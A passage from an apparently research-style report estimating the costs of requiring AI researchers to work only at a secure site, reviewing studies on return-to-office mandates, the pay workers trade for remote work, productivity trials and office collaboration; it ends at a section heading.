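Van Dijcke and colleagues found that the mandates Amazon and Google introduced in May and June 2023 had no significant effect. The p-values for job titles were 0.75 at Amazon and 0.24 at Google, and those for length of service were even higher. Unhappy employees may have had fewer alternatives. Unemployment among US technology workers had risen from 1.8 to 2.3 percent in a year, and about 35 percent of technology companies in a broad US stock index had some form of return-to-office policy.

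But Amazon had cut 27,000 jobs and Google 12,000 in the months before their mandates. Those cuts may already have removed people who would have left over the mandate, or changed the mix of staff enough to hide an effect. Van Dijcke and colleagues acknowledge they cannot separate these explanations. The results are a reason not to assume that every mandate drives out senior staff, but they do not show that mandates are harmless in a weak job market.

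In September 2024 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, announced that corporate staff would move from three required office days a week to five in January 2025. This later change is especially relevant to OpenAI, whose research jobs require three days. Fortune (2024) reported that 73 percent of 2,585 Amazon employees polled the day after the announcement on Blind, an anonymous workplace site, were considering quitting. The Strategic Organizing Center's *Amazon Corporate Worker Return-to-Office Survey* covered more than 1,000 corporate employees, and more than two-thirds said they were likely to leave within a year.

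Neither survey gives a usable departure rate. People answered the Blind poll a day after the news broke, and the Strategic Organizing Center was campaigning on the issue. There appears to be no reliable published count of people who left Amazon because of the five-day rule. Rogelberg (2024), in *Return-to-office mandates are associated with an exodus of high performers, research finds*, reported that Jassy denied that Amazon wanted to reduce its headcount.

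In the Strategic Organizing Center's survey, 45 percent of respondents said they reported to a different office from their manager. Coming in five days a week would not put them in the same office as their manager. A secure-site rule would have the same drawback at an AI company that spread its teams over several sites.

The share of workers who say they would quit also varies widely between surveys. In late 2024, 14 percent of workers in a survey by Bloom and colleagues said they would quit if ordered back to the office, according to Fortune (2024). The TianPan.co post has 76 percent in its title, but its text cites a January 2026 survey in which only 7 percent said they would quit, down from 51 percent a year earlier. Differences in wording and in who answered probably explain some of the spread. The fall to 7 percent is consistent with employees having become less confident of finding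 another job.

Remote work can also contribute to departures. *A Wave of Resignations in the Aftermath of Remote Onboarding* (2025) examines resignations over time at one large organization, including those of people who started remotely. New employees who rarely meet their colleagues may form weaker ties to the company. An on-site-only rule could therefore help an AI company keep its newest hires while driving away experienced ones, much as Van Dijcke and colleagues believe happened at Microsoft.

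### How AI researchers might respond

Researchers at OpenAI have already accepted hybrid work, so the people most opposed to the office have presumably gone elsewhere. An on-site-only rule would cost those who remain two home days a week, while SpaceX employees who had been fully remote lost five. If this reasoning is right, OpenAI would lose a smaller share of its senior staff than SpaceX did. Anthropic generally requires at least 25 percent attendance, so someone who comes in no more than that would lose almost four home days a week.

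Bloom, however, told Fortune in 2024 that people willing to return had largely done so, and that those still at home were "increasingly resistant", often because they lived far from the office and could not move. A researcher who still works from home two days a week after several years of tightening rules may have a strong reason, such as a long commute or a sick parent. The average researcher might hardly react to an on-site-only rule, but a few would almost certainly leave.

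Competition for AI researchers also puts them in a position more like that of Microsoft's staff in 2022 than Amazon's in 2023. An estimate of 14 extra departures per 1,000 staff could therefore be too low if only one developer adopted an on-site-only rule, and too high if its rivals did too. Van Dijcke and colleagues similarly argue that each company that issues a return-to-office mandate makes it easier for the next to follow.

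The direct cost of replacing people who leave would be small compared with AI salaries. Van Dijcke and colleagues cite an estimate that hiring a skilled employee costs two to four months' pay. For researchers earning $400,000, that is about $67,000 to $133,000 each, so 14 extra departures would cost between $0.9 million and $1.9 million. By comparison, a 1 percent raise for 1,000 such researchers would cost $4 million a year. Losing the knowledge and leadership of those who leave could cost much more than replacing them.

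Senior departures could also undo some of the on-site rule's security benefit. Researchers who change employers take what they know with them, and Van Dijcke and colleagues cite evidence of this in corporate research and development. If a researcher leaves over the rule and joins a developer with weaker security, a spy could try to steal the same methods there.

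## How much pay workers give up for remote work

A company that requires on-site work can try to keep staff from leaving by offering a raise, but raising everyone's pay could cost far more than replacing the people who leave. The raise needed depends on how much staff value working from home. Estimates of that value range from about 3 percent of pay in a Polish study to about a quarter of pay among US technology workers.

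### Workers' choices and employers' pay

Workers' willingness to pay for remote work is the share of pay they would give up to work from home. Economists can estimate it by asking workers to choose between jobs that differ in pay and location, or by observing the choices they make. Economists can also compare pay for on-site and remote jobs that are otherwise the same. If people dislike working on site, on-site jobs should pay more. That gap is a compensating wage difference, the extra pay an employer must offer for an unattractive feature of a job.

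The two methods can give different answers even when both are accurate. Suppose ten equally skilled engineers value working from home at 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 18 percent of pay, an average of 9 percent. If employers offer eight remote jobs and two on-site ones, the two engineers who value working from home least will take the on-site jobs, and remote jobs would pay only 2 to 4 percent less. With four remote jobs and six on-site ones, the gap would be 10 to 12 percent, even though the average value is still 9 percent.

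An AI company that ends remote work for its existing staff cannot rely on hiring only the people who care least about it. If all ten engineers worked from home, a 9 percent raise would satisfy only five of them.

### Call-center applicants

Mas and Pallais (2017), in *Valuing Alternative Work Arrangements*, built an experiment into the application form for a national call center. Each applicant read two job descriptions and chose the one they would prefer. One was always a Monday-to-Friday, 9-to-5 job in the city center. For 608 applicants, the other was the same job with the option of working from home. Mas and Pallais randomly set the pay difference, which ranged from zero to $5 an hour in favor of either job. The applicants were seeking real jobs, but their choices between the two descriptions were hypothetical.

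About a quarter of applicants did not read the descriptions carefully. On average, 14.5 percent picked the less attractive job even when it paid $5 an hour less, and presumably as many inattentive people picked the better job by luck. Mas and Pallais corrected for this with a simple formula:

observed share = true share × (1 − 2α) + α

Here α is the 14.5 percent of applicants who chose wrongly. If 80 percent of attentive applicants prefer the home job, only about 71 percent of all applicants will choose it. Correcting for these errors hardly changes the average value of working from home, but it matters for estimating how much pay the applicants who most want to work from home would give up.

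On average, applicants would give up $1.33 an hour, or about 8 percent of pay, for the option of working from home. The quarter who valued this option most would give up at least 14 percent. About a fifth chose the on-site job when both jobs paid the same, but almost nobody would take a pay cut to work on site.

Mas and Pallais also put similar choices to a nationally representative survey panel, whose members would give up an average of 10 percent of their pay to work from home. Those who already had a formal arrangement to work from home would give up 18.7 percent, compared with 8.6 percent for everyone else. An AI company that required on-site work would be taking home days away from people who already have them, so the higher figure may be the better guide.

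The value of remote work also depended on the commute, which the researchers varied at random. It was 6.9 percent of pay for a job 10 minutes away and 15.0 percent for one 40 minutes away. The longer commute adds an hour a day, or 12.5 percent of an eight-hour day, so people valued the time at roughly two-thirds of their wage. Both estimates are imprecise, but they suggest that a secure site far from where its staff live would require a larger raise.

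The experiment also measured how much more pay applicants wanted for evening and weekend shifts, which a company might need if nobody could respond to problems from home. Applicants wanted about 14 percent more to work from noon to 8 p.m., and 19 percent more for a schedule that included weekends. Even the quarter who least minded a shift from 3 to 11 p.m. wanted about 8 percent more than for an early shift. Yet few employers pay extra for such a shift, and those that do usually add 5 to 10 percent, so here too market pay is a poor guide to the average worker's preferences.

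### Surveys of employees

Barrero, Bloom and Davis (2021), in *Why Working from Home Will Stick*, used more than 30,000 survey responses from working-age Americans. They asked how people would feel about working from home two or three days a week after the pandemic. Those who liked the idea then chose the pay raise they would value equally, in bands from less than 5 percent to more than 35 percent. The average was 7 percent of pay. More than half of respondents valued the option at 5 percent or more, and nearly one in five at 15 percent or more.

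Survey respondents did not actually give up any pay, and they may not have thought hard about the amount. But after adjusting for commuting time, Mas and Pallais got similar results from job applicants (7.8 percent) and survey respondents (8.4 percent), so well-designed survey questions can give roughly accurate answers.

*Mismatch in preferences for working from home* (2022) found that workers in Poland would give up a lower share of their earnings to work remotely, 3.2 percent, and that they preferred two or three days at home to five. Employers expected remote workers to accept a 21 percent pay cut, mainly because they thought output would fall. An employer with that view would expect higher output on site to offset part of the cost of an on-site-only rule, and might offer too small a raise to keep its staff.

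### Technology workers' job choices

Cullen, Pakzad-Hurson and Perez-Truglia (2025) report a much larger estimate in *Home Sweet Home*. They recruited 1,396 US technology workers through levels.fyi, a website that collects pay data, and studied the jobs these workers accepted or expected to accept. Workers had an average of 2.4 alternatives, which could include staying in their current job. The average job paid $239,000 a year including equity, and about 82 percent of the offers allowed some remote work.

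The researchers assumed that each person chose the job with the highest value to them:

value of a job = a × ln(pay) + b × remote + everything else

"Remote" is 1 if the job allows any remote work and 0 otherwise. In the simplest version, the choices give estimates of 1.239 for a and 0.367 for b. The pay cut that exactly offsets the benefit of remote work is 1 − e^(−b/a), or 25.6 percent. In the published version, which has more than 3,000 employees, Cullen and colleagues estimate the pay cut at 25 percent.

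A worker who would take a 25.6 percent pay cut to go remote would need a larger percentage raise to return on site. If a remote job at $74,400 is as attractive as an on-site job at $100,000, the remote worker would need a raise of $25,600, or 34 percent, to move on site. A 25.6 percent raise would be more than $6,000 too small.

Much of the value of remote work seems to come from having at least some home days. The estimates imply that workers would give up about 26 percent of pay for a partly remote job and 29 percent for a fully remote one, a difference that could be due to chance. People with at least six years of experience seemed to value remote work at about 41 percent of pay, compared with 16 percent for others. That gap could also be due to chance, though it fits the evidence that Microsoft lost more senior staff after its return-to-office mandate.

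### Why the estimates differ

Technology workers earn more than most people and can do more of their work at home. When Cullen and colleagues analyzed recent answers to the survey that Barrero and colleagues run, the average share of pay that workers would give up for remote work was still 7.0 percent, but it was 15.8 percent among information technology workers earning more than $150,000. Differences in who was studied therefore account for almost half of the gap between 7 and 25.6 percent.

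Cullen and colleagues think people understate their preferences in surveys, perhaps because they worry that employers will use the answers to justify pay cuts. Real job choices avoid that problem, but remote offers were not assigned at random, so a remote job might also have a better manager or more interesting work. The estimate stayed between 24 and 30 percent when the researchers adjusted for employer ratings, benefits, location and the most common employers. They could not adjust for everything a candidate learns in an interview.

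Hidden drawbacks of well-paid jobs could also make the estimate too high. If the best-paying offers tend to involve longer hours, some people will turn them down for that reason and appear to care little about pay. The model would then underestimate a, the weight people put on pay, and overestimate b/a, the value of remote work. Mas and Pallais avoided this by setting wages at random.

The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 10.5 to 40.7 percent. For AI researchers, 15.8 percent is a reasonable middle figure because it comes from well-paid people in similar work, but the job-choice estimate is a reason to plan for a considerably higher cost.

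### Whether remote jobs pay less

Cullen and colleagues found that remote technology workers earned 1.1 percent more than comparable on-site workers. They used pay reports from levels.fyi to compare remote and on-site staff within 4,352 groups, each with the same company, job title, location and experience level. If technology workers would give up a quarter of their pay to work remotely, remote jobs should pay much less than on-site ones.

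The difference between average and marginal workers probably does not explain this. About 43 percent of the jobs in the pay data allowed remote work, so the marginal worker's preference for it should be near the middle of the range, unless a minority with very strong preferences accounts for most of the average. Cullen and colleagues suggest that employers may not yet have adjusted pay for remote work, which is still fairly new, or may use both remote work and high pay to attract the best people.

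French records support the second explanation. *The Work-from-home Wage Premium* (Li, Sauvagnat and Schmitz, 2026) linked a labor survey to company and social security data. Among people in the same occupation, industry and area, those who worked from home earned 12 percent more per hour. The gap shrank to 6.6 percent after adjusting for education, age and other personal characteristics, and to a statistically insignificant 1.1 percent after also adjusting for employer characteristics and pre-pandemic earnings. Higher-paid people had moved into remote work, and working from home had not clearly changed their pay.

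Remote work can also raise pay by giving people more employers to choose from. *Remote work expands pathways to upward career mobility* (2026) found that workers who moved into jobs open to remote work had higher wage growth and were about 2 percentage points more likely to change metropolitan area. An engineer who takes a remote job with an employer in another city may get a raise even if that employer would pay more for on-site work.

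By contrast, HR Dive reported an analysis by the job platform JobLeads of more than 121,300 technology job postings, in which nearly 86 percent of jobs paid less for remote work. Hybrid jobs paid about $2,000 less than on-site ones, and most fully remote jobs paid about $10,000 less. The comparison within companies is stronger evidence, because remote and on-site postings can come from different employers and places.

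An AI company therefore has no clear market premium for on-site work to use as an estimate of the rule's cost. Researchers may still want extra pay to give up their home days, because a rival offering the same salary with two days at home is more attractive to anyone who values those days.

### Pay for the site and pay for the clearance

Pay for cleared jobs reflects more than the requirement to work on site, so it doesn't directly measure how much workers value remote work. Clearances are scarce and slow to obtain, so a contractor may pay extra for someone who already has one, wherever that person works. The pay may also compensate workers for limits on their private lives and, in a SCIF, for working without their phones.

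Comparing three engineers can separate some of these effects. Suppose an engineer with no clearance and two home days a week earns $150,000, a cleared engineer with the same home days earns $165,000, and a cleared engineer who works entirely in a SCIF earns $175,000. Of the $25,000 gap between the highest and lowest salaries, $15,000 is for the clearance and $10,000 is for working in the SCIF. That $10,000 covers the device ban and isolated computers as well as the lost home days. The comparison is fair only if the engineers have the same occupation, seniority and city.

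An AI company that did its own vetting would have to pay workers extra to work on site, but its approval would have little value to other employers. If it required government clearances, it would also compete with contractors for people who already had them.

INSA's *Reimagining the SCIF Life* (2023) proposes financial incentives for people who spend at least 75 percent of the month in a SCIF. INSA, an association of public, private and academic organizations in intelligence and national security, suggests something like a salary bonus of 25 percent or more. The recommendation also covers on-call work, and it is unclear which of the two would earn the bonus. INSA gives no pay data for the 25 percent figure, so the figure is not evidence of what SCIF workers earn or would accept.

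One SCIF manager told an INSA forum that recruits could work from home elsewhere and "get paid a lot more". If that is typical, some SCIF jobs pay less than the remote alternative, whereas a compensating wage difference would make them pay more. Agencies and contractors may still fill these jobs with people who value the mission or care little about working from home.

### Losing one day and losing five

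Suppose an AI researcher earns $400,000 a year and works at home one day a week, and an on-site-only rule takes that day away. The survey figure of 15.8 percent is for two or three days at home a week. Spread evenly over 2.5 days, it comes to 6.3 percent a day, so the researcher would need a raise of about $25,000 to make up for the lost day.

Each additional remote day seems to be worth less to workers, so multiplying that figure by five would overstate the second researcher's loss. In the job choices that Cullen and colleagues studied, workers needed a raise only about 17 percent larger to give up a fully remote job than to give up a partly remote one. Applying that ratio to 15.8 percent gives a raise of 18.5 percent, or about $74,000, which is about three times the first researcher's raise for five times as many lost days.

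The table repeats the calculation with a lower and a higher starting figure. The 35 percent figure comes from the study by Cullen and colleagues and is the raise that would make up for giving up partly remote work, again treated as two or three remote days a week.

| Value of two or three home days | Raise for losing one day | Raise for losing five days |
|---|---|---|
| 7 percent (all workers surveyed) | $11,000 | $33,000 |
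| 15.8 percent (well-paid information technology workers) | $25,000 | $74,000 |
| 35 percent (technology workers' job choices) | $56,000 | $163,000 |

The one-day amounts are less certain than the five-day amounts because none of these studies estimated the value of a single day at home. If the first day at home is the most valuable, perhaps because a parent uses it to take a child to regular medical appointments, the raise would have to be larger. The five-day amounts leave out the cost of moving, and some people who live far away would refuse at any realistic salary. Including equity could also raise the cost, since Cullen and colleagues measured total compensation and the example uses only salary.

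The company could reduce the cost by letting the fully remote researcher keep one day at home for unprotected work. On the middle estimate, the raise needed would fall from about $74,000 to $49,000.

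## Working from home and individual output

Any extra work researchers get done on site would offset part of the raise they would need to accept a secure-site rule, and any drop in their output would add to the rule's cost. Experiments have found effects of working from home that range from a 13 percent gain in output to an 18 percent loss. Most compared people who worked at home nearly all the time with people in an office. At a company like OpenAI, the rule would cut home days from two a week to none, and only one large trial that included software engineers appears to have tested that difference.

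### Two home days or none at Trip.com

*Hybrid working from home improves retention without damaging performance* (Bloom, Han and Liang, 2024) reports a six-month trial with 1,612 graduate employees in engineering, marketing and finance at Trip.com. From August 2021 to January 2022, employees born on odd-numbered days of the month could work from home on Wednesdays and Fridays, while the rest had to come in all week. Only 518 people volunteered at first, so the company enrolled everyone else too, and the results aren't limited to volunteers. COVID-19 was rare in Shanghai at the time, and staff worked unmasked in open-plan offices.

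Trip.com bases pay and promotions partly on six-monthly reviews by managers and colleagues. On a five-point scale, the average grade for the trial period was 0.06 points higher in the office group, but this difference could easily be due to chance. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.03 points in favor of hybrid work to 0.14 points in favor of the office. Three later reviews also showed no clear difference, but Trip.com had extended hybrid work to all staff in February 2022, so those reviews could reflect only lasting effects of the six-month trial. Promotion rates were similar too, although a gap of two percentage points remained possible in two of the four half-years.

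The company also counted the lines of code that each of the 653 computer engineers uploaded every day. Bloom and colleagues found no difference between the groups and could rule out an effect larger than 10 percent in either direction, but not a smaller one, such as 5 percent. Lines of code are also a crude measure of an engineer's output, and a worse one where coding agents write much of the code.

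Volunteers worked from home on about 55 percent of the permitted days and other staff on about 40 percent, an average of 0.9 days a week, so the trial mostly measured the effect of one home day a week. If output changes in proportion to home days, a result that rules out effects of 10 percent or more at 0.9 days a week rules out only effects of 22 percent or more at two days.

An earlier version of the study, *How Hybrid Working From Home Works Out*, found that hybrid staff moved some of their work from home days to other days. They worked about 80 minutes less on home days and about 30 minutes more on other workdays and the weekend, according to the business newspaper IBJ. Output on home days alone would therefore be a misleading measure of hybrid work.

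### Resignations at Trip.com

The trial's clearest effect was on resignations. Over the six months, 7.2 percent of the office group quit, compared with 4.8 percent of the hybrid group. The confidence interval for this gap of 2.4 percentage points runs from 0.07 to 4.72, so the true effect could be close to zero or about twice the estimate. Resentment among people who had to stay in the office does not seem to explain the gap, because an even higher share of staff in the same divisions, 9.8 percent, had quit in the six months before the trial. Bloom and colleagues suspect that some of the office group stayed because they expected to get days at home later.

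| Group | Quit rate, office only | Quit rate, hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Non-managers | 8.6% | 5.3% |
| Managers | 3.0% | 3.1% |
| Women | 9.2% | 4.2% |
| Men | 6.2% | 5.2% |
| Commute over 90 minutes a day, both ways | 6.0% | 2.9% |

In the trial, managers' quit rate hardly changed, whereas Ding and colleagues found that return-to-office mandates increased departures more among managers than among junior staff. The trial is weak evidence against that finding, because only about 12 of its 395 managers quit. Its participants also gained home days they had not had before, and taking away days that people have arranged their lives around could provoke more resignations than withholding new ones.

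### Full-time home work in Shanghai and Chennai

*Does Working from Home Work?* (Bloom, Liang and colleagues, 2015) reports a large gain from working at home in an earlier experiment at the same company, then called Ctrip. Call-center staff worked at home four days a week for nine months. Of 996 employees, 503 were interested, and 249 of them qualified by having at least six months' service, broadband and a private room. The company again used birthdays to decide who worked at home.

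The home workers' performance rose by 13 percent. About 9 percentage points of the gain came from more minutes on the phone, because people took fewer breaks and sick days, and the rest came from more calls per minute. Bloom and colleagues found no loss of quality. Resignations halved, but home workers were about half as likely to be promoted as office workers with the same performance.

By contrast, working at home made data-entry workers in Chennai, India, less productive. For *Working from Home, Worker Sorting and Development*, Atkin, Schoar and Shinde (2023) set up a data-entry operation in 2017, hired 235 people for eight weeks, and randomly assigned 124 to work at home and 111 in an office. Both groups had the same laptops, tasks and pay, and had to work 35 hours a week. Those at home typed 18 percent fewer correct entries per minute. Two-thirds of the gap appeared on the first day,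 and the rest developed because office workers learned faster.

Differences in the workers and their homes probably explain much of the disagreement. Ctrip's staff already knew the job, had volunteered to work from home and had a quiet room there, and about half their pay depended on performance. The Chennai workers were new, and many had never worked in a formal office. Atkin and colleagues point out that a crowded urban home in India may be noisier than an office, whereas Ctrip's staff found their homes quieter than the call center. In a field experiment with 1,670 households in West Bengal, Ho, Jalota and Karandikar (2024) found that interruptions reduced the output of women doing data entry at home.

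Well-paid AI researchers resemble the Ctrip staff more than the Chennai workers, because they have experience and probably a quiet place to work. But neither the Ctrip job nor the Chennai job involved much collaboration, and the loss in Chennai was greater on harder tasks. Working at home full-time could therefore harm research more than call handling, even in a quiet home.

### The moves home in 2020

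The best output data on research and development staff come from HCL Technologies, an Indian information technology company that sent everyone home in March 2020. *Work from Home and Productivity* (Gibbs, Mengel and Siemroth, 2023) followed 10,384 HCL employees from April 2019 to August 2020. Supervisors set each person a monthly target, such as a number of code segments that met the client's standards, and did not change the targets when staff went home. Software on work computers recorded how long people were active.

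Gibbs and colleagues found that when employees worked from home, their output fell by about half a percentage point relative to target, while their active working time rose by 1.6 to 2.1 hours a day. They estimate that output per hour fell by 8 to 19 percent as a result. Their regressions using the logarithm of output per hour, which give very high values less weight, imply a larger fall of 25 to 28 percent. Employees also spent more time coordinating with colleagues and had less uninterrupted time.

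In most months employees hit their target exactly, so they seem to have worked until they reached it and then stopped. HCL got nearly the same output because its staff worked longer days to make up for the inefficiency. If an AI company brought people back on site, they might produce more in the same hours, or the same amount and go home earlier. The HCL data cannot show which, because the targets did not change.

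The pandemic makes the study harder to apply to an ordinary year. Employees with children at home lost more productivity, but those without children also lost a good deal. Gibbs and colleagues argue that home working was the main cause of the loss, because working hours jumped as soon as staff left the office and did not then rise and fall with infections or lockdowns. Even so, HCL had to move everyone home at once, and staff could not save difficult joint work for an office day.

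Emanuel and Harrington (2024), in *Working Remotely?*, used the pandemic closures to separate the effect of home working from differences in who chooses it. They studied the call centers of a large US retailer that had hired people for both remote and on-site jobs. Before the pandemic, remote workers answered 12 percent fewer calls an hour than on-site workers. When the offices closed and everyone worked at home, the gap shrank by 4 percentage points to 8. The 4 points are the estimated effect of working at home, and the remaining 8 reflect differences between the two groups of workers.

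The comparison is sound because a computer routed calls at random within each queue, so remote workers did not get harder calls, but it assumes that the pandemic otherwise affected both groups equally. Call quality also fell. An earlier draft, *Working Remotely or Remotely Working?* (Emanuel and Harrington 2023), found that the people who moved home kept customers on hold 11 percent longer. Junior staff with simple calls became more productive at home, while senior staff with complex calls became less productive.

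The results at HCL and the retailer suggest that working full-time from home does the most harm when people need quick help from colleagues. Hybrid work avoids some of that harm, because staff can work together in the office and alone at home. That may be why performance at Trip.com hardly changed.

### Whether people choose the place where they work best

The experiments give conflicting evidence on whether home working attracts better or worse workers. At the US retailer, people who had chosen remote jobs were less productive than on-site hires, even when everyone worked at home. In Chennai, applicants who preferred to work at home were 12 percent faster in tests before the job began. If AI researchers are like the Chennai applicants, the people most likely to leave over an on-site rule would be among the more productive. Van Dijcke and colleagues found that Microsoft lost more experienced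 staff after its mandate, which is consistent with this.

People may also know which place suits them. After the Ctrip trial, the company let everyone choose again. Half of the home workers returned to the office, especially those who had performed badly at home. Two-thirds of the office group stayed in the office, although all of them had originally volunteered to work from home. After these choices, the gain from working from home rose from 13 to 22 percent.

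A site rule would remove that choice. Suppose half of a team produces 10 percent more at home and the other half 10 percent less. A trial that sent people home at random would find no average effect. But if the half who work better at home already work there, ordering everyone on site would lower the team's output. The lack of an average effect at Trip.com may therefore understate what a company would lose.

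The Chennai experiment gives a reason to doubt this. Workers who preferred home were 27 percent less productive there than in the office, compared with 13 percent for those who preferred the office. Atkin and colleagues found this pattern most strongly among people with children or other family duties, which may be why they both want to be at home and get less done there. But the Chennai applicants stated their preference before they had tried the job, whereas Ctrip's staff could judge from nine months of their own or their colleagues' experience. Researchers who have worked a hybrid schedule for several years should know their own habits at least as well as the Ctrip staff did.

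People judge their current productivity more reliably than they remember their past productivity, though. Stroom (2025), in *Productivity and stress recollection inaccuracy*, surveyed 772 home workers during 2020 and found that they misremembered how productive they had been. The Defense Department's survey has the same weakness, because it asked teleworkers to compare their productivity with what it had been months earlier.

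*Work-From-Anywhere* (Choudhury, Foroughi and Larson, 2021) found that US patent examiners' output rose by 4.4 percent, with no increase in rework, when they were allowed to live anywhere. The examiners already worked from home, so this was not a gain from leaving the office, although writers on remote work sometimes cite it as one. Negotiations with their union limited how many could switch each month, so the timing was largely outside their control. The result is relevant to the few AI researchers who live far from a secure site and would have to move to it. It may overstate the gain for them, because patent examiners work independently and those in the study had all spent at least two years in the office.

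If patent examiners lost their work-from-home days, researchers could measure the effect of returning to the office by comparing each examiner's output before and after. Agreements signed in late 2024 protect most examiners' telework through 2029, according to JD Supra's *2025 USPTO Recap*, but the patent office ended union representation for its patent staff in August 2025.

### Trials from 2025 and 2026

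Newer studies have mostly examined customer service, and none appears to have randomly assigned AI researchers to home or office work. *Remote Work, Employee Mix, and Performance* (Aksoy, Bloom and colleagues, 2025) studied a Turkish call-center company that became fully remote. Productivity rose by 10 percent because calls were shorter in quieter homes. Fully remote employees who were initially trained in person performed better in the long run and were less likely to leave.

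A small amount of office time can also raise the output of people who otherwise work entirely from home. In *The Value of One Office Day a Month*, Aksoy, Bloom and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 248 fully remote customer-service employees either to stay at home or to spend one day a month in the office together. They found that the office group came to handle 7.8 percent more calls an hour, that resignations fell by a third, and that the benefits were about five times the cost.

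Multiplying that gain by the number of office days added by a site rule would overstate the rule's benefit, because someone who attends three days a week already has twelve or more office days a month, and probably most of the gain. The result is more relevant to researchers who seldom come in, but it suggests that a company could get much of the gain without banning working from home.

An experiment in Bangladesh varied office attendance among staff at the headquarters of BRAC, a large development organization. Harvard Magazine's *Hybrid Work's Sweet Spot* (2022) reports that people who came in on 9 to 14 days during the nine-week trial sent more emails than others, and to a wider range of colleagues. These email measures do not show how much work they finished.

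### The change in output to expect

The full-time studies can be converted into a rough estimate for a hybrid researcher. Suppose someone works five days a week, *h* of them at home, and produces *r* times as much on a home day as on an office day. If all five days move on site, output changes by:

change = 5 ÷ [(5 − h) + h × r] − 1

In Chennai, a day at home produced 82 percent as much work as a day in the office (*r* = 0.82). At that rate, a person who works from home two days a week would produce 3 + (2 × 0.82), or 4.64 office days' worth of work. Working in the office full-time would raise this to 5, a gain of 8 percent. At Ctrip, employees who worked from home four days out of five produced 13 percent more overall, which implies about 16 percent more output on each home day.

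| Workers | Home day compared with office day | Change from losing one home day | Two home days | Four home days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ctrip call-center staff | 16% higher | −3% | −6% | −12% |
| US retailer's call-center staff | 4% lower | +1% | +2% | +3% |
| HCL research and development staff | 8–19% lower per hour | +2% to +4% | +3% to +8% | +7% to +18% |
| Chennai data-entry workers | 18% lower | +4% | +8% | +17% |

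These figures are based on the assumption that a home day has the same effect in a hybrid week as in a fully remote one. This probably exaggerates both gains and losses, because hybrid staff can choose which tasks to do at home. The Trip.com results need no such conversion and suggest a change close to zero. For a researcher who loses two home days, a reasonable central estimate is therefore no change in individual output, with a range from a 6 percent loss to an 8 percent gain. For one lost day, the range is about half as wide.

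The uncertainty is greater for someone who comes in only one day a week. Bloom and colleagues thought their results would probably extend to schedules with two or four office days, but were unsure about one day or less. Judging by the table, such a person could gain substantially from coming in. The HCL staff are the closest match in occupation, but their figures come from the pandemic and measure output per hour.

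Even if losing two home days raised output by 8 percent, the most favorable result, the gain might not cover the cost of the rule. For a researcher earning $400,000, that gain is worth $32,000 a year if their work is worth their salary. On the middle estimate of willingness to pay, the company would have to offer a raise of about $50,000 to make up for the two lost days. The gain would cover the raise only if the researcher's work were worth at least 1.6 times their salary, which may well be true of the best researchers.

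None of these experiments tested the loss of evening and weekend access. Trip.com's employees worked an average of 8.6 hours a day, far less than some AI researchers. The table therefore leaves out protected work that researchers now do at home after a day in the office. A company would have to estimate the loss of this work separately and subtract it from any gain.

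## Working apart and the quality of collaboration, training and ideas

Trials of individual output can miss some benefits of an office. A researcher at home may finish as much work as before, while a junior colleague loses half a day to a problem the researcher would have noticed in the office. If an on-site-only rule restored that kind of help, the gain would offset some of the rule's drawbacks. But the best evidence for such a gain comes from teams that sit together, and a secure site can separate teammates as well as bring them together.

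### Feedback and training

Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais (2023, revised 2026) studied software engineers at a large US online retailer from 2019 to 2024 in *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers*. Some teams at its headquarters sat in one building, while others were split between two buildings ten minutes' walk apart, often because no desk near the team was free when someone joined. Colleagues review each engineer's code before it goes live. While the offices were open, engineers on one-building teams received 23.9 percent more written comments per program than those on two-building teams. The gap shrank to 7.1 percent when everyone worked from home during the pandemic. Adjusting for differences between engineers, Emanuel and colleagues estimate that sitting near teammates raised feedback by 18.3 percent, or about 1.5 comments per program.

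Comments from people outside the team showed no such change, so the one-building teams probably did not simply have projects that needed more review. The comments that disappeared were also disproportionately useful, judging by a model the researchers trained on other engineers' ratings.

Code quality also improved after the retailer began requiring three office days a week. Engineers whose whole team belonged to the headquarters were 2.2 percentage points less likely than those on geographically scattered teams to add files that someone later deleted, and 1.4 points less likely to introduce a serious bug. Of all programs, 15 percent included files that someone later deleted and 3.5 percent had serious bugs. The newest and youngest engineers improved most. The benefit also lasted, as engineers who had sat with their teams before the pandemic wrote better code even when everyone was at home.

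This took up senior engineers' time. While the offices were open, senior engineers on one-building teams wrote 0.76 fewer programs a month for the main code base than those on two-building teams, a large difference given that a typical engineer wrote about two. Under the three-day rule, engineers on headquarters teams wrote 11.7 percent fewer programs than those on scattered teams, and experienced staff accounted for the drop.

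In the short run, the better code from teams that sit together does not make up for the smaller quantity. Suppose a scattered team writes 100 programs and 15 of them include files that someone later deletes, leaving 85 lasting programs. A team that sits together would write 88, of which about 11 would include such files, leaving 77. Any net gain has to come later, from the skills of the junior staff, and the employer may not keep all of it. During the closures, other companies hired away 1.2 percent of engineers from the one-building teams each month, compared with 0.9 percent from the two-building teams.

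The main weakness of this evidence is that it all comes from one company with a young workforce. Its engineers were 29 years old and had been there for 1.4 years on average, so they probably had more to learn from each other than established AI researchers would. The code-quality results also come from a comparison in which the two kinds of team differed more in age and experience. Engineers who now get much of their feedback from coding agents may depend less on nearby colleagues.

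### Contact between groups

People also learn from colleagues on other teams, whom they seldom have a reason to call. In *The effects of remote work on collaboration among information workers*, Yang, Holtz and colleagues measured how these contacts changed when Microsoft sent its staff home in 2020. They used data on the emails, calendars, messages, calls and working hours of 61,182 US employees from December 2019 to June 2020.

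*The Effects of Remote Work on Collaboration* (Holtz, 2021) reports that about 18 percent of employees had worked from home before the pandemic. Those employees went through the pandemic without changing where they worked, so the study estimates the effect of remote work by subtracting the change in their behavior from the change among people who moved home.

The share of collaboration time that employees spent with people in other groups fell by about 25 percent, which would take a 20 percent share down to 15 percent. People added fewer new contacts and dropped fewer old ones. They spent less time in meetings and calls overall and relied more on email and instant messages. For many of these effects, about half came from colleagues working remotely rather than from the employee's own move to remote work, so a person who returns to the office alone would recover only part of the loss.

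Yang and colleagues measured changes in communication, but not whether the work got worse. An engineer who talks to fewer people in other groups may miss a useful idea or may avoid a pointless meeting. The method also depends on the pandemic having affected both sets of employees equally, although people used to working from home may have coped better. The data exclude teams that routinely handle particularly sensitive information, which limits how far the findings apply to a secure site. Those teams may already have had few outside contacts to lose.

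### Ideas by video and in hybrid teams

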